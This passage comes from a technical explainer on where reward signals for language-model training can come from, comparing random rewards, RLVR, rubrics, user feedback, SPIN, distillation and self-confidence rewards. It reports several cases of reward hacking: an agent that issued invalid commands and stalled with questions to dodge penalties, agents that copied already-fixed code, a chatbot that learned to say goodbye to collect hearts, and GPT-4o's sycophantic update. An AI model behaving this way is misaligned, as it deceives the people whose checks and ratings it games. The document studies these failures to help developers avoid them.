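| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The answers and rewards were the same for both checkpoints, so the difference must come from the model. The prompt also matters. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs on a later checkpoint rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%.

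The average gains are much smaller than the best ones, and finding the run that reached 80% means testing all 16 against correct answers. Those answers are a source of feedback even though they aren't used in the reward, and a team without such a source couldn't tell its best run from its worst.

Training with random rewards might also make the model much worse. Clay and colleagues trained an SFT version of OLMo 3 with random rewards on 100 maths prompts, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%, with little change on other subjects. When they trained it on 10,000 varied prompts, all its measured abilities collapsed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when trained on narrow maths prompts, but with broad prompts it hardly improved on one maths test and got worse on another.

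*Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. But none of the proposed explanations involves the model learning from the reward which answers are correct. Random rewards can make a useful habit more frequent if the model already has it, but they can't teach the model facts such as how much notice a landlord must give.

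### What still works without a score

A better prompt is the cheapest option. For example, the housing lawyer's rule about asking where the tenant lives could go into the prompt without anyone comparing two answers. But trying ten prompts and keeping the best one requires a way to judge the results.

Further pretraining needs only text. A developer could continue next-token prediction on tenancy law or medical records, and the model would absorb some of the facts and vocabulary. This can also prepare the model for reinforcement learning if a score becomes available later. Mao and colleagues compared two OLMo checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of their arithmetic problems. After training with rewards for correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

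SFT on example answers is the nearest substitute for reinforcement learning, and it is much more stable because every token of an example provides a training signal. In one of Verma's runs, 313 steps raised the share of tokens that the model predicted correctly from 75.4% to 93.3%. Verma recommends SFT over reinforcement learning anyway for a fixed format, a tone or a set procedure.

But someone must already have judged the examples to be good. A hospital's old discharge letters are useful because doctors wrote them with care and other doctors relied on them. For the proposal whose effects will show only in fifty years, SFT could teach a model to write like a policy analyst. The model's proposals couldn't be better than the ones it copied, and nobody would know which of those were good.

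Fine-tuning a model on its own unselected answers doesn't help either, because the average update is zero, as it is with a constant reward.

### What imitation can't correct

SFT trains a model only on what the demonstrator wrote, so the model's own mistakes never appear in the data. Verma fine-tuned a search agent on thousands of expert examples, many of which showed a second search after poor results. On a real question, the agent searched once, got mediocre results and answered anyway. It had learned to imitate searching, but nothing in its training had marked a hasty answer as a failure.

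The three-answer example shows the difference numerically. Suppose answer 1 gives the wrong notice period and answers 2 and 3 are both correct, but the demonstration happens to match answer 2.

| | Answer 1 (wrong) | Answer 2 (correct) | Answer 3 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in logit from SFT on answer 2 | −0.50 | +0.70 | −0.20 |
| Average change from scores of 0, 1 and 1 | −0.25 | +0.15 | +0.10 |

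SFT lowers the probability of both other answers in proportion to how likely they were, whether or not they are mistakes, while training on the score lowers only the mistake's probability. More demonstrations would eventually include answer 3, but somebody would have to think of it and write it. With a score, training can reward answer 3 when the model produces it.

Even when answers can be scored, reinforcement learning may improve a model only modestly. Verma found that training on a small budget raised first-attempt accuracy by about two percentage points, while the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 64 tries fell by about three. The training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. More detailed scoring can sometimes produce larger gains. On a single AIME problem, Clay and colleagues raised a model's success rate from about 4% to 10% by rewarding the final answer,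 and to 92% by also rewarding correct intermediate steps. They needed to know what a correct solution looked like to give that partial credit.

### Why best-of-N and DPO need a judgment too

Best-of-N selection doesn't change the model, but it still needs a way to score the N answers. If they all get the same score, the choice is random and the selected answer is no better than a single sample. Generating 16 answers then takes 16 times as much compute for the same quality. A developer could choose by the model's own confidence instead, but He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that rewards of this kind only reinforce the answers the model was already most likely to give.

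DPO depends on a judgment for every pair. Suppose a coin toss decides which answer counts as chosen. Writing m for the difference inside σ in the DPO loss, the average loss is

−½ · log σ(m) − ½ · log σ(−m).

With meaningless labels, the average DPO loss is 0.69 when m is 0 and 0.81 when m is 1 or −1. It is lowest at m = 0, where the policy has the same relative preference between the two answers as the reference model. DPO therefore has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a constant reward. In practice, the policy would also fit the noise in a finite set of random labels.

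### A checklist for diagnosing a project

A team that says it has no preference data may be missing only the dataset, the money to label it, or any way to tell good answers from bad. The team can usually find out which by spending a few days on a small sample.

1. Sample eight answers to each of 50 real prompts and read them. If nearly all of them fail in the same way, the starting model is the problem, and labels won't fix it yet. A few hundred well-formed examples for SFT were enough to get Verma's search agent producing answers that earned different rewards.

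2. Choose two clearly different answers to each prompt and have two people who know the subject pick the better one independently. Coin tosses would agree on about 25 of the 50 pairs, and on 32 or more only about 3% of the time. If agreement is near 25, give the people clearer instructions, more time and a search engine, then repeat the test on new pairs.

3. Check the choices against something other than opinion, such as a patient's record, a statute or a later outcome. People can agree because they share a taste for long answers. For matters of taste, such as the tone of a reply, the intended users' preferences are the standard.

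4. If the people can tell the answers apart, give the same pairs to an AI judge, or write a program that checks part of the answer. If either works well enough, only the dataset is missing. The team can create one cheaply or score answers directly during training.

5. If only expensive specialists can tell, the labelling budget is the constraint, and the $50,000 plan fits best.

6. If nobody and nothing can tell, there is no feedback source, and the team shouldn't start reinforcement learning. It can still use prompting, further pretraining and SFT. It can also look for a part of the task that something can score. Nobody can judge a fifty-year policy today, but an economist can check its costings and a lawyer can check whether it conflicts with existing law.

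7. If training goes ahead, run a second copy with random rewards, a control that the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends. Compare both copies with the starting model on test prompts that played no part in training. If the real reward does no better than the random one, the labels are not what improved the model.

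## Rewards that do not need a preference dataset

A team that can tell good answers from bad doesn't have to start by collecting comparisons. It may be able to use a published reward model or check answers with a program. Experts can write down what a good answer contains. A company with a popular product can observe what its users do, and a team with good example answers or a stronger model can train its own model towards those. All of these methods still depend on somebody's judgment, but that judgment may cost less, or somebody else may already have paid for it.

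### Somebody else's reward model

The quickest option is to download a public reward model and use its scores on the policy's sampled answers as the reward. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) did this in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, using about 7,500 real user requests and a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. They first fine-tuned each policy on Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to 6,000 other prompts, which taught it to write out its reasoning before replying. Then they trained it with GRPO.

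| Test | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, before | After | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench (chat, −100 to 100) | −7.0 | 50.4 | 22.2 | 46.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 32.1 | 58.7 | 37.1 | 50.5 |
| Creative writing | 55.0 | 84.3 | 49.8 | 75.6 |
| Exact instructions | 23.8 | 22.1 | 28.2 | 20.1 |
| General knowledge | 70.0 | 70.0 | 75.4 | 71.5 |

Part of the gain came from fine-tuning on Gemini's answers, which alone raised Llama's WildBench score to 14.3. The rest is still large for a team that bought no labels. But the gains are in chat and writing, which AI judges score, and both models got worse at following exact instructions. The reward model is a likely cause. Malik and colleagues found that on RewardBench 2, an earlier version of it picked the answer that obeyed an exact instruction only 42.5% of the time, when guessing would give 25%.

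The Qwen column is also surprising because Qwen improved with a reward model built on Llama. Malik and colleagues had found that public reward models often barely helped a policy that started from a different language model, and a weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap. The results may conflict because the two experiments measured different things. Malik and colleagues averaged nine standard tests of various abilities, while Qwen's gains were mostly in chat. A mismatched reward model may teach a pleasant chat style without improving much else.

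The mismatch arises because a public reward model was trained on comparisons of other models' answers. If a policy has habits that those models lacked, the comparisons don't show how to score them. Benchmark scores don't reliably reveal this problem, a shortcoming that Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) calls a "critical limitation".

A team can reduce the mismatch by downloading a public dataset and training its own reward model from the same starting point as its policy. This takes computing and engineering time but no new labels. The dataset's prompts should resemble those used in reinforcement learning.

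Neither approach helps with questions the original labelers never saw. For example, Nvidia's public pairs leave out legal advice, and no public dataset will cover a company's house style.

### Answers that a program can check

RLVR uses no reward model. It became the standard way to train reasoning models after *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes an experimental model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model using GRPO, without SFT. It gave equal weight to a reward for a correct final answer and a reward for putting the reasoning between the right markers. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

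Each training step used 32 questions and 16 answers to each, so the full 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million answers. A program scored them for almost nothing. Paying people $25 an hour to do it, at three minutes per answer, would have cost about $6.7 million. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the finished R1 cost $294,000 to train, on top of about $6 million for the base model.

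DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit the reward models' mistakes in long training runs. But R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions. To fix these problems, DeepSeek built R1 with several thousand conversational examples, more supervised fine-tuning, and a second round of reinforcement learning that did use preferences.

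DeepSeek-R1, the model that made RLVR famous, still used a preference dataset, though an AI judge labeled it. The judge was DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, which judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and trained a helpfulness reward model on them. It trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe". DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training encouraged the policy to exploit them.

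A formula can sometimes replace preference data. To stop R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek rewarded it for using a higher share of words in the intended language. This slightly lowered test scores but made the reasoning easier to read.

Few qualities are that easy to count, and skill at checkable problems doesn't automatically carry over to the rest. Bhaskar and colleagues found that several models that had learned to reason mainly from mathematics scored 10 to 25 points lower than their own models on average across chat and creative writing.

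A program that checks only the outcome also gives little information about the steps that led to it. Suppose a shopping agent has to buy a lotion of a given size, scent and price, and puts a body wash in the basket. The purchase fails, and the useful steps earn no more than the mistake. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI annotator to read each attempt and mark which requirements each step met or broke. Choosing the wrong product then reduces the credit for size and scent, which depend on the product, but not the credit for price. On a test of household planning, this raised the success rate by up to 10 points over a similar method with the same training budget, but it requires an AI judge, which the checking program was meant to make unnecessary.

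### What checkable tasks cost

Published school mathematics problems already come with answers, but training an agent to use a spreadsheet or fix a bug takes more preparation. The developer needs an environment (the simulated software that the agent operates), instructions, and a program that checks whether the agent succeeded.

For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment startups about this market. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, but an unusually complex programming task can cost $20,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. Exclusive use costs four or five times as much as a shared licence. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that a replica of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a faithful copy of a complex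 product such as Slack can cost around $300,000.

At these prices, $500,000 buys between 250 and 2,500 tasks. The same money would buy about 179,000 comparisons under the general-labeling budget. The two purchases aren't equivalent, because a developer can use one task to score any number of attempts and use it again for the next model. RLVR for agents is still expensive, because each task costs far more than a comparison.

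Spending less on tasks can also cost more overall. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. A $200 task with a faulty checker would waste most of that.

Writing a good checker is difficult because the instructions, the starting state and the test must all fit together. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes an agent that operates graphical interfaces, uses a language model to generate tasks and requires each checker R to satisfy

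R(starting state) = 0 and R(completed example) = 1.

These conditions catch a checker that gives a reward for doing nothing or rejects the intended solution, but they don't catch every mistake. If the task is to create a table of revenue by region, a checker that only looks for a new sheet called "Revenue" would satisfy both conditions, but it would also accept an empty sheet. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a second stage that tests the checkers against the instructions and repairs them.

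Agents find many of the remaining loopholes. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a model asked to fix a bug may look up a later version of the code in which a programmer has already fixed it. Several interviewees thought the most important quality of an environment was that it resists such cheating.

Tasks must also suit the model's current ability. Buyers often want the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time. If every attempt in a group fails, the group provides no training signal for GRPO. At a 2% success rate, a group of 64 attempts has about a 73% chance of including a success, while a group of 16 has a 28% chance. When the success rate reaches around 70%, a developer may discard the task and buy a harder one.

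### Rubrics

Many answers contain some parts that are right or wrong even though no program can check the whole. With a rubric, an AI judge can check those parts one at a time. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward as

r = Σ w · c / Σ w,

where c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is that criterion's weight. With a single criterion, "matches the known answer", this is ordinary RLVR.

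One of their examples is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with severe acidosis. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with only about 150 to avoid overcorrecting. An answer with the correct calculation that recommends the full 780 might receive these marks.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
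| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 in the first four hours | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | No |
| Avoids ignoring the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No |

Its reward is 2.4 / 5.3, or about 0.45, although it recommends five times the intended dose. GRPO would penalize this answer if the others in its group scored higher, but reinforce it if they scored lower. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, perhaps because a judge can mark down the whole answer for a dangerous dose.

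One experiment compared ways of producing rubrics by training Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The trained models were tested on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers (SFT) | 20.4% |
| Judge's score without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score with an expert answer to compare | 31.7% |
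| AI-written rubrics, no expert answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics based on expert answers | 35.9% |

AI-written rubrics did about as well as physicians' rubrics when the AI model was given an expert answer. Rubrics written without one were hardly better than asking the judge to compare each answer with the expert's. Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric method beat that comparison by only 0.3 points, though they call the improvement significant. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

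HealthBench favours this kind of training because it also marks answers against rubrics. In the main experiments, GPT-4o mini both supplied the rewards and scored the results, so some of the improvement may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o mini scores highly. A smaller improvement on multiple-choice science questions, up to 7% relative, is better evidence that the models learned something more general.

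Experts are the main expense. At the typical rates platforms advertise for medicine and nursing, three hours spent on a question, an ideal answer and a rubric would cost $111 to $540. Preparing 3,500 prompts this way would cost roughly $390,000 to $1.9 million in wages. If expert answers already exist, as they do in many textbooks and medical records, an AI model can write the criteria and save much of that. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o to write rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts from existing reference answers.

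More recent methods combine rubrics with programs. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a single reward for answers that are only partly checkable, and trains on them and fully checkable problems in the same stage. For a hospital's discharge letters, a program could check that every prescribed drug appears while a judge decides whether a patient would understand the instructions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes an experiment in which checkable rewards for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better together than either did alone. Rubrics can also help in mathematics by penalizing bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

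*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubric rewards depend strongly on the quality of the judge. Its title suggests that training can tolerate some wrong rewards, but the shared biases of AI judges don't cancel out as random errors do. Even a good judge can't make up for a missing criterion. If the rubric for a discharge letter omits tone, the policy can receive the full reward for a letter that frightens the patient.

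### What users do

Companies with a popular product receive judgments without asking for them. Cursor, a code editor with AI features, suggests changes as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts one by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simple version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, showing it earns on average

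0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The policy therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the model had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, the number accepted hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected, which is useful but isn't evidence that the model writes better code.

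This kind of training needs a lot of traffic and fast deployment. Cursor's model handles over 400 million requests a day. The reward applies only to suggestions from the current version, so each training step requires releasing a new version to users and collecting their responses, which takes an hour and a half to two hours.

Cursor later extended the method to Composer, an agent that makes larger changes to code. In an A/B test, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report two ways the agent exploited the reward. Cursor had been discarding any attempt with an invalid command, so Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. It also asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because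 it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing the reward.

Programmers have a practical reason to reject bad code, but in ordinary conversation people's reactions show whether they liked a reply, which is a much weaker guide to its quality. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot at Meta on heart emojis, called Love reactions. They fitted a reward model to a million replies, 100,000 of which had received a heart. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one, so collecting 100,000 hearts takes roughly 100 million replies.

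The heart model was one of three rewards, alongside a helpfulness model and a safety model that were both trained on annotators' preferences. The researchers varied only the heart model's weight, then had each version answer at least a million prompts from users.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | none | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | none | −4% | −16% |
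| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is about 280 extra hearts per million replies. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the policy learned to say goodbye, sometimes after every message. It also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. The helpfulness score fell by 16% in the version with the 28% gain, although the paper's introduction describes that gain as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

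The heart model predicted well which versions users would react to, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier models. It was poor at telling true replies from false ones and sometimes marked down justified refusals. Hearts measure popularity, as did the Reddit votes that made poor labels. Without the two reward models trained on annotators' preferences, nothing in the training would have penalized cheerful wrong answers, so this method reduced the need for a preference dataset but did not remove it.

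*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a later Meta system for conversational characters, is more cautious about user signals. The system's developers built models to predict several kinds of user behaviour but used only two of the predictions, whether someone would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up. These helped select examples for further training. The paper says that how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning "remains an open research question".

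### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User feedback can mislead badly, as OpenAI found when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal had seemed useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this reward and other changes, including more use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, had together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The case therefore doesn't prove that the ratings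 alone were responsible.

OpenAI's tests had mostly looked good, and so had an A/B test with a small number of users. But if people enjoy flattery when they rate a reply, they will probably enjoy it in an A/B test too, so the test can't reveal the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

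A team that uses ratings as a reward should therefore measure the result another way. It could have experts who don't use the product read a sample of replies, or check whether people are still satisfied weeks later.

### Example answers as winners

A set of good example answers also contains judgments, since somebody thought each answer was worth imitating. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles introduced in 2024, turns the examples into comparisons without any labelers. The model writes its own answer to each prompt. Training then treats the example as the winner and the model's answer as the loser, using the DPO loss:

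loss = −log σ( β · log[ π(example) / π_t(example) ] − β · log[ π(own) / π_t(own) ] )

Here π_t is the model at the start of round t, which generated the losing answers. After each round, the improved model generates the losing answers for the next round.

SPIN starts out very much like SFT. In the earlier three-answer example, its first small step would change the logits in the same proportions as SFT does on average, so it would also lower the logit of the correct answer that nobody demonstrated. The methods diverge later, as SPIN gives less weight to pairs it already separates well and more to those where the model's own answer still resembles the demonstrated one.

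The experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter chat model that had already been through SFT and used 50,000 prompts from the same training set. Over several rounds, the model's average score on six standard tests rose from 58.1 to 63.2. ChatGPT had written the examples, so the "human" side of each comparison was another model's output.

Training ends when the model's answers are indistinguishable from the examples, because the labels are then no better than random. SPIN therefore can't make a model better than the people or model that wrote the examples. It labels the model's answer as the worse one even when that answer is better than the example.

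The cost of using SPIN comes from its SFT examples, which are free in a public dataset but expensive when professionals write them. SPIN is most useful to a team that has already paid for SFT examples and wants to get more out of them.

### A stronger model as teacher

On-policy distillation uses a stronger model's probabilities as the reward. The model in training, called the student, writes an answer. The teacher then reads it and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The reward for a token is

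log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token).

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is about −2.3. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the reward is about +1.1. The average reward is the negative of the KL divergence between the two models, so the student maximizes it by matching the teacher exactly.

This addresses the problem with Verma's search agent, whose SFT data included none of its own mistakes. When the student stops searching after one poor result, a good teacher assigns a low probability to the first words of the hasty answer, which penalizes those words. The student also gets 500 rewards for a 500-token answer, instead of the single reward a checker would give.

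In 2025, Alibaba reported a direct comparison of reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation for its Qwen3 models. An 8-billion-parameter student that had already imitated a teacher's answers solved 55.0% of the 2024 AIME problems. From there, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. The 1,800 hours don't include the time needed to train the teacher, which a team can avoid only if someone else has released a teacher model.

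Step-by-step rewards can work better than distillation when a task has checkable answers. The ones Chen and colleagues tested on mathematics produced better results than OmniOPD, a recent form of on-policy distillation, for models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters.

The method also needs the teacher's probability for each token the student generated. Models with public weights usually make these probabilities available, but many commercial services don't, and a service's terms may prohibit using its output this way. The method is simplest when both models split text into the same tokens. The student also learns the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher is confidently wrong about how much notice a landlord must give, the student gets its highest reward for repeating the error.

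### The substitutes compared

| Substitute | Who supplies the judgment | Main cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reward model or dataset | The people or AI judges who labeled it | Testing it, or retraining on the team's own starting model | Unreliable scores for answers unlike those in the dataset |
| Checkable answers (RLVR) | Whoever wrote the solutions and tests | Building tasks and environments, often $200 to $2,000 per task | The policy exploits gaps in the checker, and tone and style go unmeasured |
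| Rubrics | Experts who write criteria, and an AI judge that applies them | Hours of expert work | The policy neglects whatever the criteria leave out |
| User behaviour | The product's users | Heavy traffic and frequent releases | Flattery, or avoiding tasks that might earn a penalty |
| SPIN | The authors of the example answers | Writing the examples | No improvement beyond the examples |
| On-policy distillation | A stronger model | Running the teacher and getting access to its probabilities | The student copies the teacher's mistakes |

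## Rewards taken from the model's own outputs and from unlabelled text

Unlike the substitutes in the previous section, which take their judgments from outside the model being trained, an intrinsic reward is computed only from the model's own answers and their probabilities, so it needs no labels, tests or teacher. In 2025 several teams found that such rewards could improve a model almost as much as rewards based on correct answers, but in longer runs since then, the improvement has usually reversed. Rewards can also be based on ordinary unlabelled text, which, unlike the model's own outputs, can correctly state facts that the model gets wrong.

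### Confidence and agreement

One kind of intrinsic reward measures confidence, using the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor that rewards answers for which those probabilities are far from evenly spread. Their measure, self-certainty, is

r = (1/T) · Σ KL( U ‖ p_t ),

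where T is the number of tokens in the answer, p_t is the model's set of probabilities at token t, and U gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, probabilities of 0.25 each would score 0. A split of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 would score 0.43, and a split of 0.97 and three times 0.01 would score 2.08.

Other confidence rewards use entropy, which is high when a model is undecided and zero when it is certain:

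r = −(1/T) · Σ H(p_t), with H(p) = −Σ p · log p.

That version is called token-level entropy. Trajectory-level entropy looks only at the tokens the model actually wrote and averages the logarithms of their probabilities.

The second kind of reward measures agreement. The model answers the same question many times, and a program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one. Then

r = 1 if an answer matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise.

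None of these formulas includes the correct answer, so they work only to the extent that a model tends to be right when it is confident or consistent. In mathematics it often is, because mistakes lead to many different answers, while correct solutions all lead to the same one.

### The gains reported in 2025

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), trained models on test questions without using the answers. For each question, they sampled 64 responses, took the majority answer as the label, and trained on 32 of the responses with GRPO. The table gives the percentage of problems solved before and after training. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

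| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The result in the first row is the best known but the least reliable. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved with random rewards, so much of its gain may have little to do with the vote. The Llama result is better evidence, since random rewards barely helped models from that family.

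At the start of training on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was right 37% of the time, but 92% of the individual rewards were right. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the correct answer is 3 and eight samples give 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5 and 6. The majority answer, 2, is wrong, but the five samples with other answers are also wrong and correctly receive a reward of 0.

But the 92% makes the rewards look better than they are. If the label were the correct answer, all eight samples would earn 0 and the group would give GRPO no training signal. Using the vote as the label instead gives the three samples that answered 2 an advantage of about 1.3 each, so training makes that wrong answer more likely.

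Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems and compared self-certainty with a majority-style vote and with correct answers.

| Test | Before | Correct answers | Vote | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.3 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| Predicting a program's output | 23.6 | 34.1 | 29.9 | 41.6 |
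| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 3.7 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 7.1 |

Rewarding self-certainty gave slightly worse results on mathematics than rewarding correct answers, but clearly better results on code, even though the model had trained only on mathematics. Chat scores nearly doubled with either reward, although correct maths answers contain no information about which chat replies people like. The most likely explanation is that any of the three rewards helped an untrained base model to follow instructions and finish its answers properly.

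### How each round sharpens the majority answer

He and colleagues showed mathematically what an agreement reward does to a single problem. The best policy for a given reward, as derived earlier, multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. Since r is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the rest, one round of training can multiply the odds of the majority answer by at most e^(1/β). If the policy gives that answer with probability p, the new probability is at most

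p · e^(1/β) / [ p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p ].

With β = 1, the odds grow by a factor of about 2.7 per round. For a majority answer that starts with a probability of 0.40, the upper limits are as follows.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Second most common answer | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| All other answers | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

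If the majority answer is right, the model becomes reliable. If the second answer is right, the model's chance of giving it falls from 35% to 4%. The reward curve looks the same in both cases, with the average reward rising from 0.40 to 0.93.

Real training moves only part of the way to the limit in each round. The calculation also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy each time. A penalty measured from the original reference model would cap the majority answer's probability at 0.64 in this example, but developers usually choose a much smaller β. With β at 0.005, the value Zhao and colleagues used, the cap is practically 1.

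The proof assumes that the majority answer stays the same from round to round and that every round makes it more likely. To check this, He and colleagues used four problems, with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answer's share began between 7% and 15% and rose to at least 98.5% within 50 steps. They also extended the analysis to confidence rewards, which likewise strengthen whatever the model already prefers.

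Training on single problems gave the same result. He et al. took 25 problems from MATH-500 and trained a separate copy of the model on each for 100 steps, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 cases, the copy became more confident without changing whether its answer was right. Two copies went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

### From parity to collapse

On a full dataset the damage takes longer to appear. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 maths problems, once with majority votes and once with correct answers. The majority-vote run at first matched or beat the other on three sets of competition problems, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

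The team varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples, but performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. A run that combined the most stable choices still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data. The reward formula makes this unsurprising, because a policy that answered 7 to every question would always agree with itself and so receive the maximum reward.

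The five intrinsic rewards in the experiment failed in different ways.

| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Self-certainty | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Probability of the whole answer | Answers became very short |
| Token-level entropy | Answers filled up with repeated text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Answers filled up with repeated text |

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a ten-token answer scores 0.60 and a hundred-token answer scores 0.006, so a reward based on this probability favours short answers. Averaging over tokens removes that incentive but encourages repetition, because a phrase the model has just written is easy to predict and repeating it raises the average.

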